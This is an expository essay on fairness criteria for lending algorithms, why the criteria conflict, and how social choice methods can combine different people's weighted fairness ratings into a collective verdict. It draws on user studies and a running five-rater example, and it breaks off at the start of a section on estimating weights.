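# Combining individual fairness ratings of an algorithm into a collective verdict

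## Fairness criteria, individual ratings and the collective verdict

Algorithms help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release on bail, and researchers have spent the past decade asking when such decisions are fair. The question is partly statistical, because an analyst can count how often an algorithm errs for each social group. It also involves values, because the same counts can satisfy one standard of fairness and breach another, and people disagree about which standard matters most. A bank, a regulator or a citizens' panel that needs a single answer must combine these differing judgements. Social choice theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines as the study of collective decision procedures and mechanisms, provides methods for doing this. It grew out of eighteenth-century French work on voting by Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles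 de Borda, and it now covers ratings and judgements as well as votes.

### Five fairness criteria

Suppose a lender uses an algorithm to approve or refuse applicants from two groups, a and b. Write Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, Ŷ = 1 for an applicant whom the algorithm approves, and G for the applicant's group. A fairness criterion is a stated condition that the algorithm can meet to some degree. The simplest, demographic parity (or statistical parity), asks for equal approval rates:

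Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

Repayment plays no part in this formula, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected to it for that reason. A lender could meet it by approving creditworthy applicants in one group and uncreditworthy ones in the other, as long as the percentages matched. And whenever the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor. Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity instead. Among people who would repay, the chance of approval, known as the true positive rate or TPR, must be the same in both groups:

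Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

Predictive equality makes the matching demand for people who would default. Their chance of approval is the false positive rate, or FPR:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) defines predictive equality, which requires equal false positive rates across groups, for bail hearings. There, a false positive is a defendant held in jail who would have committed no violent crime. In lending, a false positive is a loan that goes bad. The same formula therefore applies to a different harm in each setting, and a person might reasonably care about it in one but not in the other.

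Calibration concerns the score S behind the decision. A given score must go with the same repayment rate in both groups, for every value s:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b)

Some authors also require that a score of 0.7 correspond to a repayment rate of 70% in each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, distinguishes calibration from predictive parity, which concerns only the people on one side of a cut-off. For a lender, predictive parity means that approved applicants repay at the same rate in each group; that rate is the positive predictive value (PPV). When the score is simply yes or no, calibration guarantees predictive parity. A score with more than two values can be calibrated and still fail predictive parity, because one group's approved applicants may be concentrated just above the cut-off while the other group's score well above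 it.

These four criteria are all forms of group fairness: they compare statistics between social groups. Individual fairness compares people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from a distance d(x, y) that records how different two people are for the task at hand, with 0 for identical and 1 for as different as can be. The algorithm M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and the test is

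D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the distance between the two people's outcome probabilities. If two applicants lie 0.1 apart and the algorithm approves one with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.5, the gap of 0.2 exceeds 0.1 and the test fails. The hard part is d. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, in public and open to revision. Despite the similar name, individual fairness has nothing to do with an individual rating, which is one person's overall score for an algorithm.

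### Why the criteria conflict

Each criterion sounds like a modest request. Chouldechova showed with a line of algebra why a lender can seldom grant them all. Let p be a group's base rate, here the share of its applicants who would repay. Out of the whole group, a share p × TPR get a loan and repay it, and a share (1 − p) × FPR get a loan and default. PPV is the first share divided by the sum of the two. Rearranged, that gives

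FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

The identity holds inside every group, whoever makes the decisions. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the lender approves nobody who would default or nobody who would repay. Take 1,000 applicants in each group, a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.6 in both, and base rates of 0.5 and 0.2:

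| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 300 | 120 |
| Would default and get a loan | 75 | 30 |
| All who get a loan | 375 | 150 |
| False positive rate | 75 / 500 = 0.15 | 30 / 800 = 0.0375 |

This lender satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity exactly. It fails predictive equality, because one group's false positive rate is four times the other's, and demographic parity, because it approves 37.5% of one group and 15% of the other.

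The lender can close the gap in false positive rates, but doing so creates another disparity. Cutting group a's TPR from 0.6 to 0.15 lowers its false positive rate to 0.0375 and leaves PPV unchanged, but a creditworthy applicant in group a is then only a quarter as likely to be approved as one in group b. Alternatively, the lender can apply group a's TPR of 0.6 and false positive rate of 0.15 to both groups. Only half of group b's approved applicants then repay, compared with 80% in group a.

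The same conflict arises for scores as for decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered calibration alongside two balance conditions: people who would repay should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who would default. They proved that all three conditions hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting all three approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies regardless of how the scores are produced, so it also applies to scores from a panel of experienced loan officers.

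Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, examined which of seven common fairness criteria for yes/no decisions can hold together. The criteria are demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality, predictive parity, and three that require groups to have the same value of a given measure: accuracy, the ratio of false negatives to false positives, and, in lending, the share of people refused a loan who would have repaid it. They counted a combination as possible only if the error counts could still vary over a range of values, and only if this held across a range of unequal base rates. By this test, every pair of criteria is possible, as are 5 of the 35 sets of three, but no set of four is. The twelve maximal combinations, to which no other criterion on the list can be added, are seven pairs and the five possible triples.

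Demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity form one of the impossible triples. If approval rates and PPV are equal across groups, then approved applicants who would repay make up the same share of all applicants in each group. Equal opportunity requires that share to be proportional to the group's base rate. Both conditions can hold only when the base rates are equal or when nobody who would repay gets a loan.

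Demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality count as one of the five possible triples, even though, as Defrance and De Bie point out, only an essentially random classifier satisfies all three. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) reaches a more negative result for three broader notions: independence (the score has the same distribution in both groups), separation (the same holds among repayers and among defaulters) and sufficiency (a score means the same in both groups). With unequal base rates, no score that predicts anything meets any two of them, except a perfect one. This is consistent with Defrance and De Bie's result because, for a yes/no decision, separation combines two of their criteria and sufficiency combines two others, so a pair of broad notions amounts to three or four narrow ones.

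Lengthening the list of criteria does not ensure that an algorithm meets every possible criterion. Smola and Smola's main theorem is that whenever the two groups' data differ at all, an algorithm can pass every item on a finite checklist and still violate some further criterion, even with equal base rates. The proof does not guarantee that anyone would care about that further criterion, which can be an arbitrary function of applicants' data. But the theorem does mean that whoever draws up the list is making a choice that mathematics does not determine.

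All the results that depend on base rates treat those rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead lets people change their behavior in response to the algorithm. A decision-maker can then, in principle, steer the groups towards equal base rates, removing the conflict between fairness criteria. This is a long-run remedy, so it does little for someone who has to judge a lending algorithm on this year's applicants.

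### Why informed people disagree

Two people can agree on an algorithm's error rates and still reach opposite conclusions about whether it is fair. In *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, Raghavan (2024) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, as a disagreement about the right measure of bias rather than about the data. He adds that the same difficulty arises in lending, hiring and housing.

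The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* sorts the moral ideas behind the rival measures into families. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends calibration because using a score that means different things for different groups treats people differently on account of their group. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King ask instead whether the decision-maker cares equally about each group, and they take an uneven ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence that it does not. Both camps want like cases treated alike, but they disagree about whether two applicants are alike when they have the same score or when both would in fact repay. More data on the algorithm will not settle that disagreement. Other critics doubt that any statistic captures fairness, and a scheme built on criteria cannot represent their view.

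Studies of lay people find the same spread. In *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), 26 people without AI expertise assessed a credit-rating model. They made 128 pairings of a personal feature, such as gender or age, with a fairness metric. They chose counterfactual fairness (the outcome stays the same if only that feature changes) 31 times, a metric of their own design 28 times and equal opportunity 20 times. Nobody chose demographic parity, although it is among the metrics specialists use most. *EARN Fairness* (2024), also set in credit rating, found no overall favourite among 18 participants.

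Yokota and Nakao (2025) found the sharpest opposition in a larger study, *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*. They asked 837 American crowdworkers to choose between two hypothetical hiring models 20 times, and inferred from the choices how much each person valued seven metrics. One cluster of 41 people valued equal opportunity and played down the ratio of selection rates between Black and white applicants (demographic parity in ratio form). Another cluster, of 22, did the reverse. The two biggest clusters, 89% of the sample, showed no marked preference for or against any fairness metric. Almost all the participants said they had built a machine learning model, so the study is better evidence that the opposing groups exist than of how large they are among the public.

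Some disagreement arises from differences in what raters know. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) reports experiments in which learning how groups differed in performance strongly influenced people's fairness judgements, and participants did not always see strict equality as the fairest result. Sharing the facts before asking for ratings should remove this source of disagreement. The remaining disagreement is about how much each criterion matters.

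### From criteria to a verdict in two steps

The basic model represents that difference with weights. A rater is a person whose fairness assessment counts. Rater i gives each criterion k a weight w_ik, the share of importance the rater attaches to it, and each rater's weights sum to 1. An analyst supplies a criterion score x_k between 0 and 1, which measures how far the algorithm meets criterion k. The individual rating is the weighted sum

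r_i = Σ_k w_ik × x_k

A rule F then combines the n ratings into one collective score, F(r_1, ..., r_n). If that score reaches a threshold t, the collective verdict is that the algorithm is fair.

Each rater combines the fairness criteria by deciding how much equal approval rates matter to her relative to equal treatment of good borrowers, regardless of anyone else's opinion. Combining different people's ratings raises the political questions of how much each rater should count and whether a 0.7 from one rater means the same as a 0.7 from another. Voting rules can also give some people more weight than others, but from here on "weight" always refers to the weight of a criterion.

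Published work often addresses only how to combine criteria. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025), for example, combines eight metrics using weights that stakeholders can adjust, but leaves open whose weights should be used when several stakeholders set their own. The statistical model that Yokota and Nakao fitted to their participants' choices is also a weighted sum, though its weights could be negative and did not have to sum to 1. Telukunta (2024), in *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, estimated public preferences over group fairness notions from 85 people's feedback on a tool that predicts whether a kidney offer will succeed.

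The model leaves two decisions implicit. One is how to turn a criterion into a score. The lender in the table above approves 37.5% of group a and 15% of group b. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a demographic parity score of 0.4, while subtracting the gap between them from 1 gives 0.775. With a threshold of 0.6, a rater who cared only about demographic parity would call the lender unfair using the ratio and fair using the difference, with the same values in both cases. The ratio has a precedent in American employment guidelines, which treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. Raters should know which measure the analyst has picked before they answer.

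The weighted sum also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, but not everyone reasons that way. In Luo and colleagues' study, many of the metrics that participants created combined two existing ones because the participant wanted both to hold at once. And 20 of the 26 participants used different metrics for different features, such as equal opportunity for foreign workers and another metric for gender. A single weight per criterion cannot express this. The weighted sum is best treated as a first approximation of how people judge, useful because it is simple enough to estimate and check.

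### Profiles, rules and three kinds of input

Social choice theory calls the full list of everyone's inputs a profile. An aggregation rule is a function that assigns a collective result to every possible profile, including profiles that never arise. Two committees with different procedures are using the same rule if they would reach the same result for every profile. Five people who each answer yes or no can produce 32 profiles, so if the group's answer may be yes, no or a tie, there are 3 to the power of 32 possible rules, or nearly two quadrillion.

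Theorists narrow the choice of rules by stating conditions, or axioms, that a good rule should meet. Universal domain requires the rule to work for every possible combination of individual ratings. Anonymity requires that swapping two people's ratings leave the result unchanged. Neutrality requires equal treatment of the options. This last condition is disputable in fairness assessment, because a regulator may want to presume an algorithm unfair unless there is strong support for calling it fair.

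Raters can submit cardinal ratings, rankings or yes/no judgements. Cardinal ratings are numbers whose sizes carry meaning, like the r_i above. They contain the most information, but a rule that adds or averages them relies on comparability, the assumption that the same number means the same degree of fairness when different people give it. Rankings record only the order in which a rater places the algorithms, not how far apart they are. They need no common scale, but they cannot show whether even the top-ranked algorithm is acceptable, and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem limits what any rule can do with them when there are three or more options. Yes/no judgements record only whether each rater considers an algorithm fair. Each rater therefore applies a threshold privately before the judgements are combined, whereas with cardinal ratings the group applies one at the end.

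Anyone who has the ratings can work out the rankings and, given a threshold, the yes/no judgements. The reverse is impossible.

### Two lending algorithms and five raters

A small example will carry these ideas through the rest of the discussion. A lender is choosing between algorithm A and algorithm B, and an analyst has scored both on three criteria:

| | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Calibration |
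|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Algorithm B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The numbers are invented. If the demographic parity score is a ratio of approval rates, A approves one group at a fifth of the other's rate, and B at four-fifths. The scores A assigns come much closer than B's to meaning the same thing in both groups. Engineers could perhaps improve either algorithm. But if calibration takes its yes/no form, predictive parity, they cannot bring all three fairness scores to 1 while base rates differ, because the three criteria are then the impossible triple from Defrance and De Bie's list.

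Five raters, R1 to R5, accept all six scores but weigh the criteria differently. Their weights appear in the order demographic parity, equal opportunity, calibration. The threshold is 0.6.

| Rater | Weights | Rating of A | Rating of B | Ranks first | Judges fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.56 | A | A only |
| R2 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.61 | A | both |
| R3 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.60 | A | both |
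| R4 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.75 | B | B only |
| R5 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.78 | B | B only |

R1's rating of A, for instance, is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.77. The profile of ratings is (0.77, 0.66, 0.68, 0.32, 0.25) for A and (0.56, 0.61, 0.60, 0.75, 0.78) for B.

The last two columns leave out much of the information in the ratings. R2 prefers A by 0.05 and R5 prefers B by 0.53, but a ranking shows only which algorithm each rater prefers. R2 and R3 each give A and B the same yes/no answer, although both raters think A is fairer. R3's rating of B is also exactly at the threshold, so she would have called B unfair if the analyst had measured its calibration at 0.49 instead of 0.5.

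## Choosing who rates the algorithm and what they are asked

The running example assumed five raters who could each state three weights. A lender or regulator has to find such people and decide what to ask them. An aggregation rule cannot do this, because it needs a profile as input. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues more generally that social choice methods seem unable to settle questions of standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation.

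### Who counts as a rater

The people an algorithm decides about have the most direct claim to rate it, because its errors harm them and they may know of harms that the lender's data doesn't record. Anna Lenhart's *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that the American government recruit such people as representatives. Her model is the Food and Drug Administration's Patient Representative Program, which trains patients to take part in overseeing drug development, including the choice of what a clinical trial measures. Lenhart suggests piloting the idea in government purchasing of AI systems and in the writing of technical standards. She also warns of "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people for show and gives them no influence over the result.

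Even a sincere lender would struggle to assemble the group. It can write to past applicants, but not to people who never applied because they expected a refusal. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues describe identifying and reaching all the relevant groups as a practical challenge for AI projects of this kind. Applicants also have a personal interest in the answer. Earlier research had found that people tend to see a system as fairer when it decides in their favour. For this reason, Luo, Nakao and colleagues never told the participants in their credit-rating study how the model would classify them, but a panel of real applicants would already know their own results.

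A random sample of the public dilutes that interest. It includes savers, taxpayers and future borrowers, who would all live under any public rule the verdict supports. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* argues that democratic processes can give decisions about AI a legitimacy that good reasons alone do not provide, because people have actively endorsed the outcome. But most members of a random sample have little at stake and have never compared two error rates. Eight of the 18 lay participants in *EARN Fairness* found the material mentally taxing, even with an interactive tool built to explain it.

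Experts do not have that difficulty, and they are more likely to notice when two criteria cannot both be satisfied. But their expertise mainly helps with scoring the algorithm on each criterion. A statistician can measure how far approval rates differ but has no special authority on how much the difference matters. Experts also disagree with each other. *EARN Fairness* cites earlier research on loans in which data scientists preferred group fairness while lending specialists looked mainly at individual fairness. It is sensible to have experts supply the scores and others supply the weights, though this leaves open who chooses the criteria.

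A mixed panel can give each group a fixed share of the total weight, regardless of the group's size. If 10 experts and 90 applicants take part and each group holds half the weight, one expert counts as much as nine applicants. This preserves anonymity within each group but not between them. The organiser should choose and justify the split before seeing any ratings, because a different split can change the verdict.

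"The public" is an ambiguous term. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) asks whether it means a system's users, the people who take part in studies and polls, or anyone who wants to report something. Dai has used posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT to learn about its users, and she concedes that this is a very particular way to define a public. Defining the public as users suits a chatbot better than a credit model, because the people who use a credit model are loan officers, not applicants.

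Studies and polls give researchers control over the questions but remove people from the setting in which they normally encounter the system. Dai also doubts that the participants represent anyone else. A typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states. She thinks polls can support coarse judgements but advises against reading more than about one significant figure into them, so a collective score of 0.61 would not show that an algorithm had passed a threshold of 0.6.

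In open reporting, people raise concerns before a researcher has framed a question. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue for using such reports to evaluate systems already in use. Because people who file reports have usually run into a problem, their reports are useful for discovering a criterion that nobody had listed, but not for estimating how much weight the wider population gives it.

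*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that voters in social choice theory need not be people, so ethical principles could rank the options instead of human raters. If the three criteria in the running example are the voters, algorithm A wins by two to one, because it scores higher on equal opportunity and calibration, while B scores higher on demographic parity. But each criterion has an equal vote, so whoever chose the criteria has largely decided the result. The paper adds that people could choose the principles in an earlier vote, but someone would still have to decide which people take part.

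### Scores, rankings, weights and home-made criteria

Raters can give their views in several formats, and the choice limits what anyone can do with the answers later.

| Raters supply | What the analyst learns | What the analyst loses | Rules available |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overall score for the algorithm | How fair the rater finds it, for whatever reason | The reason | Mean, median or minimum of the scores, given comparability |
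| A ranking of criteria | Which criteria come first | The distance between them, and any rating of the algorithm | Voting rules for rankings, applied to the criteria |
| Explicit weights | How the rater trades listed criteria against each other | Criteria off the list, and refusals to trade | Averages of the weights, plus any rule for ratings |
| Their own criteria | What an expert's list left out | A common list to average over | Votes on each rater's yes/no result |

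An overall score is the easiest rating to give, and it can reflect considerations that no analyst thought of. It also mixes the rater's values with their beliefs about the facts. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* presented 28 versions of a cancer-prediction scenario to 85 participants, who rated three models in each version from 1 to 7. The versions varied in how accurate a model trained on each racial group alone would be and in how much training data each group had. Participants who often accepted a gap in accuracy between the groups were less willing to accept it if they attributed it to unbalanced data. Two raters with the same values could therefore give different scores because they made different guesses about what caused a disparity.

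Raters with different weights can also give the same rating. In the running example, R3's weights give algorithm B a rating of 0.60. A rater who cared only about equal opportunity would also give it 0.60, as would one who put a third of the weight on demographic parity and two-thirds on calibration. If engineers raised B's calibration score from 0.5 to 0.8, these three people's ratings would become 0.72, 0.60 and 0.80. Nobody could have predicted these changes from the three identical ratings alone. With each person's ratings of several algorithms, an analyst can start to infer the weights behind them, as researchers did in the kidney-transplant surveys.

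A rater's ranking of the criteria is sometimes, but not always, enough to determine their verdict on each algorithm. R5 puts demographic parity first, equal opportunity second and calibration last. Any weights in that order rate A below 0.6 and B above 0.63, so the ranking alone shows that R5 considers B fair and A unfair. R1 has the opposite order, which is not enough to determine even which algorithm R1 rates higher. R1's actual weights favour A by 0.77 to 0.56, but weights of 0.35 on calibration, 0.33 on equal opportunity and 0.32 on demographic parity follow the same order and favour B by 0.63 to 0.61.

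Explicit weights remove this uncertainty, and the analyst can apply them to any algorithm with known criterion scores. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) describes three ways to get from individual answers to a shared decision rule: fit one model to everybody's pooled answers, fit a model to each person and have the models vote, or combine the individual models directly. Each uses more information about individuals than the one before. A person's explicit weights are already an individual model, so the last method can combine them without fitting anything first. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) does this by scaling each stakeholder's weights to a common length, taking their mean, and using the result as the objective for allocating donor hearts. It is still unclear whether people have such weights to report.

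### Evidence on disagreement

Lin Luo of the University of Glasgow led three relevant studies. All three used the same German data on 1,000 loan applicants and recruited lay people through university and social media channels, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies.

Participants in *EARN Fairness* each spent an hour with a tool that explained eight fairness metrics. They ranked their top three and set thresholds. Seven people put conditional statistical parity first, which requires equal approval rates among applicants who are alike in some relevant respect, such as employment or savings. Six chose counterfactual fairness, and five chose consistency, which checks whether an applicant gets the same prediction as the most similar other applicants. Equal opportunity and equalized odds (equal opportunity plus predictive equality) each got one first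 place. Two people had joint favourites, so the counts add up to 20.

Participants agreed more in their full rankings than in their first choices. Conditional statistical parity was in the top three for 15 of the 18 participants. In a Borda-style count, with three points for first place, two for second and one for third, it gets 36 points. No other metric can get more than 23, however the two tied rankings are scored. Asking participants only for their favourite would have produced a near tie between metrics, without showing that most participants ranked conditional statistical parity highly.

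Participants who agreed on metrics could still differ in how strict they were. Three participants had the same top three metrics, but the largest gaps they would tolerate between subgroups (combinations such as young women) were 5%, 10% and 20%. Across all 18 participants, the tolerated gap between groups ranged from 0% to 30%, with a mean of 9.28%.

Luo, Nakao and colleagues asked participants for more detail in sessions of nearly two hours. Participants paired features with metrics, set a threshold for each pair, and could then reorder their priorities. On average, they selected six of the 20 available features. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most common choices, with 21 people each, but 15 people also chose whether the applicant had a telephone. Ten of the 26 participants changed their priorities at the end. An assessor who asks for weights only at the start may therefore record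 opinions that raters would later revise.

That study also shows how a format can exclude people. The researchers recruited 30 participants but left four out of the analysis because those four judged fairness by which features the model should use, while the study was about outcomes. This was reasonable for the research question, but a regulator who did the same would discard some raters' views before counting the rest.

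The wording of the task matters as well. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026), in *Utility on the brain*, ran a laboratory experiment in Zurich with 109 participants, all with a scientific or technical background and 23 years old on average. They considered a model that picked 88% of white job seekers and 67% of Black job seekers for a coaching programme. An unguided group chose directly among four measures, each described as a plain ratio. A guided group answered two questions instead. One asked who benefits: everyone who gets coaching, only those who then find a job, or everyone the model classifies correctly. The other asked whether the comparison should cover all job seekers or only those who would find a job with coaching. Each pair of answers led to one of the same four measures. The published figures imply these totals:

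| Measure to compare across the two groups | Unguided (54 people) | Guided (55 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19 | 6 |
| Share who get coaching (demographic parity) | 14 | 8 |
| Equal opportunity | 17 | 31 |
| Share who get coaching and find a job | 4 | 10 |

The two groups clearly chose differently, but it is less clear that moral reflection explains the difference. Three of the six possible pairs of answers led to equal opportunity, so someone answering at random would end up there half the time, and Kandul and colleagues could not distinguish the guided group's choices from random ones. They emphasize the rise in the last measure, which best fits their theory, but that rise is based on only ten people compared with four.

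Participants then calculated the gap on their chosen measure and rated the allocation's fairness. The two groups' ratings did not differ detectably. Ratings fell by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale for every 10 percentage points added to the gap, but each measure came with one fixed gap, so the experiment cannot fully separate a dislike of the gap from an effect of the measure. A questionnaire's structure can therefore change which criterion people choose without changing their overall judgement. An assessor who combines weights should ask every rater identical questions, and ideally ask for an overall score too, as a check.

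### When people do not think in weights

The latest study from the Glasgow group gave participants more freedom. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, first asked 18 people what fairness meant to them in their own words. Researchers then explained the standard metrics and helped each person turn those ideas into something measurable, with software that offered ready-made metrics, ways to combine them, and building blocks for new ones. The participants produced 47 criteria:

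| Type of criterion | Number |
|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 |
| A combination of existing metrics | 8 |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 |
| A rule about the decision procedure | 18 |

Twelve of the 18 people wrote at least one procedural rule. Ten of these rules banned certain features from the model's training, such as gender, foreign-worker status and telephone ownership. Others allowed a feature but limited its influence, or required credit history to matter most. The software probably did not suggest the bans, because it had no way to express them and the researchers had to code them by hand. None of the criteria in the running example would detect a violation of these rules.

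Procedural rules are easy to add to the basic model. For example, "Gender is not among the inputs" is a criterion that scores 1 or 0, and a rater can weight it like any other. The ways people combined criteria are harder to fit into the model. The software let participants weight each metric in a combination, but nobody did, and all eight combinations required every part to hold at once. Thirteen participants also set priorities among their separate criteria. Eight of them required a certain number of criteria to pass, including two who required all of them, and the other five required only their top priorities to pass.

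Applied to the two lending algorithms, rules of this sort give the following verdicts:

| Rater's rule | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| All three criteria must reach 0.5 | Unfair | Fair |
| All three must reach 0.6 | Unfair | Unfair |
| Any two must reach 0.6 | Fair | Fair |
| Calibration, the top priority, must reach 0.6 | Fair | Unfair |

No set of weights can reproduce the rule that all three criteria must reach 0.5. An algorithm that scores 0.5 on everything passes with a weighted sum of 0.5, so the threshold can be at most 0.5. An algorithm that scores 0.4 on one criterion and 1 on the other two must fail. If the low criterion has weight w, the weighted sum is 0.4w + (1 − w), or 1 − 0.6w, which is below 0.5 only when w is more than five-sixths. Any of the three criteria could be the low one, so every weight would have to exceed five-sixths, which is impossible because the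 weights sum to 1.

One repair is to replace each criterion score with 1 if it reaches the rater's own pass mark and 0 otherwise. "Any two must pass" then corresponds to weights of one-third each and a threshold of two-thirds, and "all must pass" to the same weights and a threshold of 1. Weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 rank algorithms by a strict order of priority among the criteria, because passing one criterion counts for more than passing all those below it. But raters now have different scores for the same algorithm and different thresholds. A rating of two-thirds means "fair" from someone who requires two passes and "unfair" from someone who requires three, so averaging the two makes no sense, although the raters' yes/no judgements can still be used.

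*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory for inputs of this kind. Each person i assigns a utility u_i(c) to every option c, has a personal threshold τ_i, and approves the option exactly when u_i(c) ≥ τ_i. A rule then returns the options that society accepts, which may be all of them or none. The simplest rule accepts every option that at least a fraction α of people approve. Dong and colleagues prove that only rules of this form satisfy anonymity and three other conditions: the verdict on one option does not depend on the others, two options get the same verdict if each person rates them the same, and an extra approval never turns acceptance into rejection.

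This rule does not need comparability, since it never compares one person's rating with another's. However, the verdict depends on where each person sets their threshold. With a common threshold of 0.6, three of the five raters in the running example judge A fair and four judge B fair. If R2 and R3 instead require 0.65, A keeps its three approvals but B drops to two, so a majority now rejects B even though no rating has changed.

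A further problem arises when raters invent their own criteria and their lists do not overlap. If the analyst pools the lists and gives zero weight to every criterion a person left out, criteria that person never thought of are treated as if they had been rejected. It is safer to add a second round in which the analyst merges similar criteria, shows everyone the pooled list, and only then asks for weights, pass marks or priorities.

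### Discussing before rating

The participants in *EARN Fairness* then negotiated. The researchers formed three teams of six, placing people with similar rankings in different teams, and gave each team an hour to agree unanimously on a metric. One member of the third team did not attend.

Team 1 narrowed the options by majority vote until it split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. It decided to apply conditional statistical parity to subgroups first, then use counterfactual fairness for a second look when someone complains. In Team 2, everyone presented a top three and nobody changed their mind. A vote on a joint list failed because the members would accept only unanimous decisions. They resolved the deadlock with a combination similar to Team 1's, adding consistency as a further backup. Two members dominated Team 3's debate, and the team chose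 the same two metrics as Team 1 but put counterfactual fairness first.

All three packages contain conditional statistical parity, the metric that a Borda count of the private rankings would have picked. A formula could have found much of what the teams agreed on without a meeting. In the meetings, the teams also gave the metrics different roles, with one to screen the model and another to handle what the first misses, which no formula could have derived from the ballots. Such a package is also easier to accept than a single metric, because most people keep something they wanted. The teams did not have to agree on a threshold or judge a particular model, and their differences might have returned if they had.

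Discussion can also correct mistakes. About 65% of the unguided participants in Kandul and colleagues' experiment expected their own choice of measure to be the most popular, and hearing others' reasons would have corrected many of them. A participant in Team 1 realized during the talks how hard it would be to explain who counts as a similar applicant. *Experimental Publics*, a paper on public testing of generative AI, distinguishes deliberative feedback like this from instrumental feedback. It links the distinction to Walter Lippmann and John Dewey's debate over how far a democracy should rely on experts or on its citizens. Lippmann doubted that ordinary people could master the detail of public questions, while Dewey thought they could become competent by working through shared problems together.

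When people rate an algorithm alone, quiet raters count as much as talkative ones, nobody yields to pressure, and the method works for thousands of people. Discussion can undo these advantages, and a negotiated answer doesn't show how many members still disagree with it. *EARN Fairness* recorded preferences privately before the talks but not afterwards, so readers can't tell whether members of Team 3 were persuaded or just gave in.

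Both teams also used aggregation rules. Team 1 relied on majority voting. Team 2 insisted on unanimity, which gave each member a veto, so it agreed on almost nothing. Discussion therefore works better before applying a formula than in place of one. A careful assessor would give raters the same facts, collect their ratings privately, let them talk, and collect private ratings again. The assessor would then aggregate the second set and compare it with the first to see how much the discussion changed people's ratings.

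## Estimating people's weights from their ratings

Many people can say how fair an algorithm seems to them but not how much weight they give calibration. If they rate several algorithms with known criterion scores, an analyst can work backwards from the ratings to the weights. R1 in the running example rated algorithm A 0.77 and algorithm B 0.56. Call R1's unknown weights on demographic parity, equal opportunity and calibration w₁, w₂ and w₃. The two ratings, plus the rule that weights sum to 1, give three equations:

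0.2w₁ + 0.7w₂ + 0.9w₃ = 0.77
0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 0.56
w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

The only solution is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which are R1's actual weights.

Small errors in the ratings can make the calculated weights badly wrong. If R1 had rated A at 0.78, the solution would be 0, 0.6 and 0.4, and equal opportunity would appear to be R1's main concern instead of calibration. If R1 had rounded the ratings to 0.8 and 0.6, the solution would be −1, 4 and −2, which can't be weights because two of them are negative. People do round their ratings and change their minds between questions, so researchers collect more ratings than the algebra requires and add a model of the errors.

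### From hidden weights to a seven-point answer

Telukunta's 2024 kidney-transplant study introduced a method of this kind for fairness criteria. It recruited 85 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the answers of 75, excluding eight who had technical problems and two who failed attention checks. The sample was younger and better educated than the American population, and 3.4% of it was Hispanic, compared with 18% in the census.

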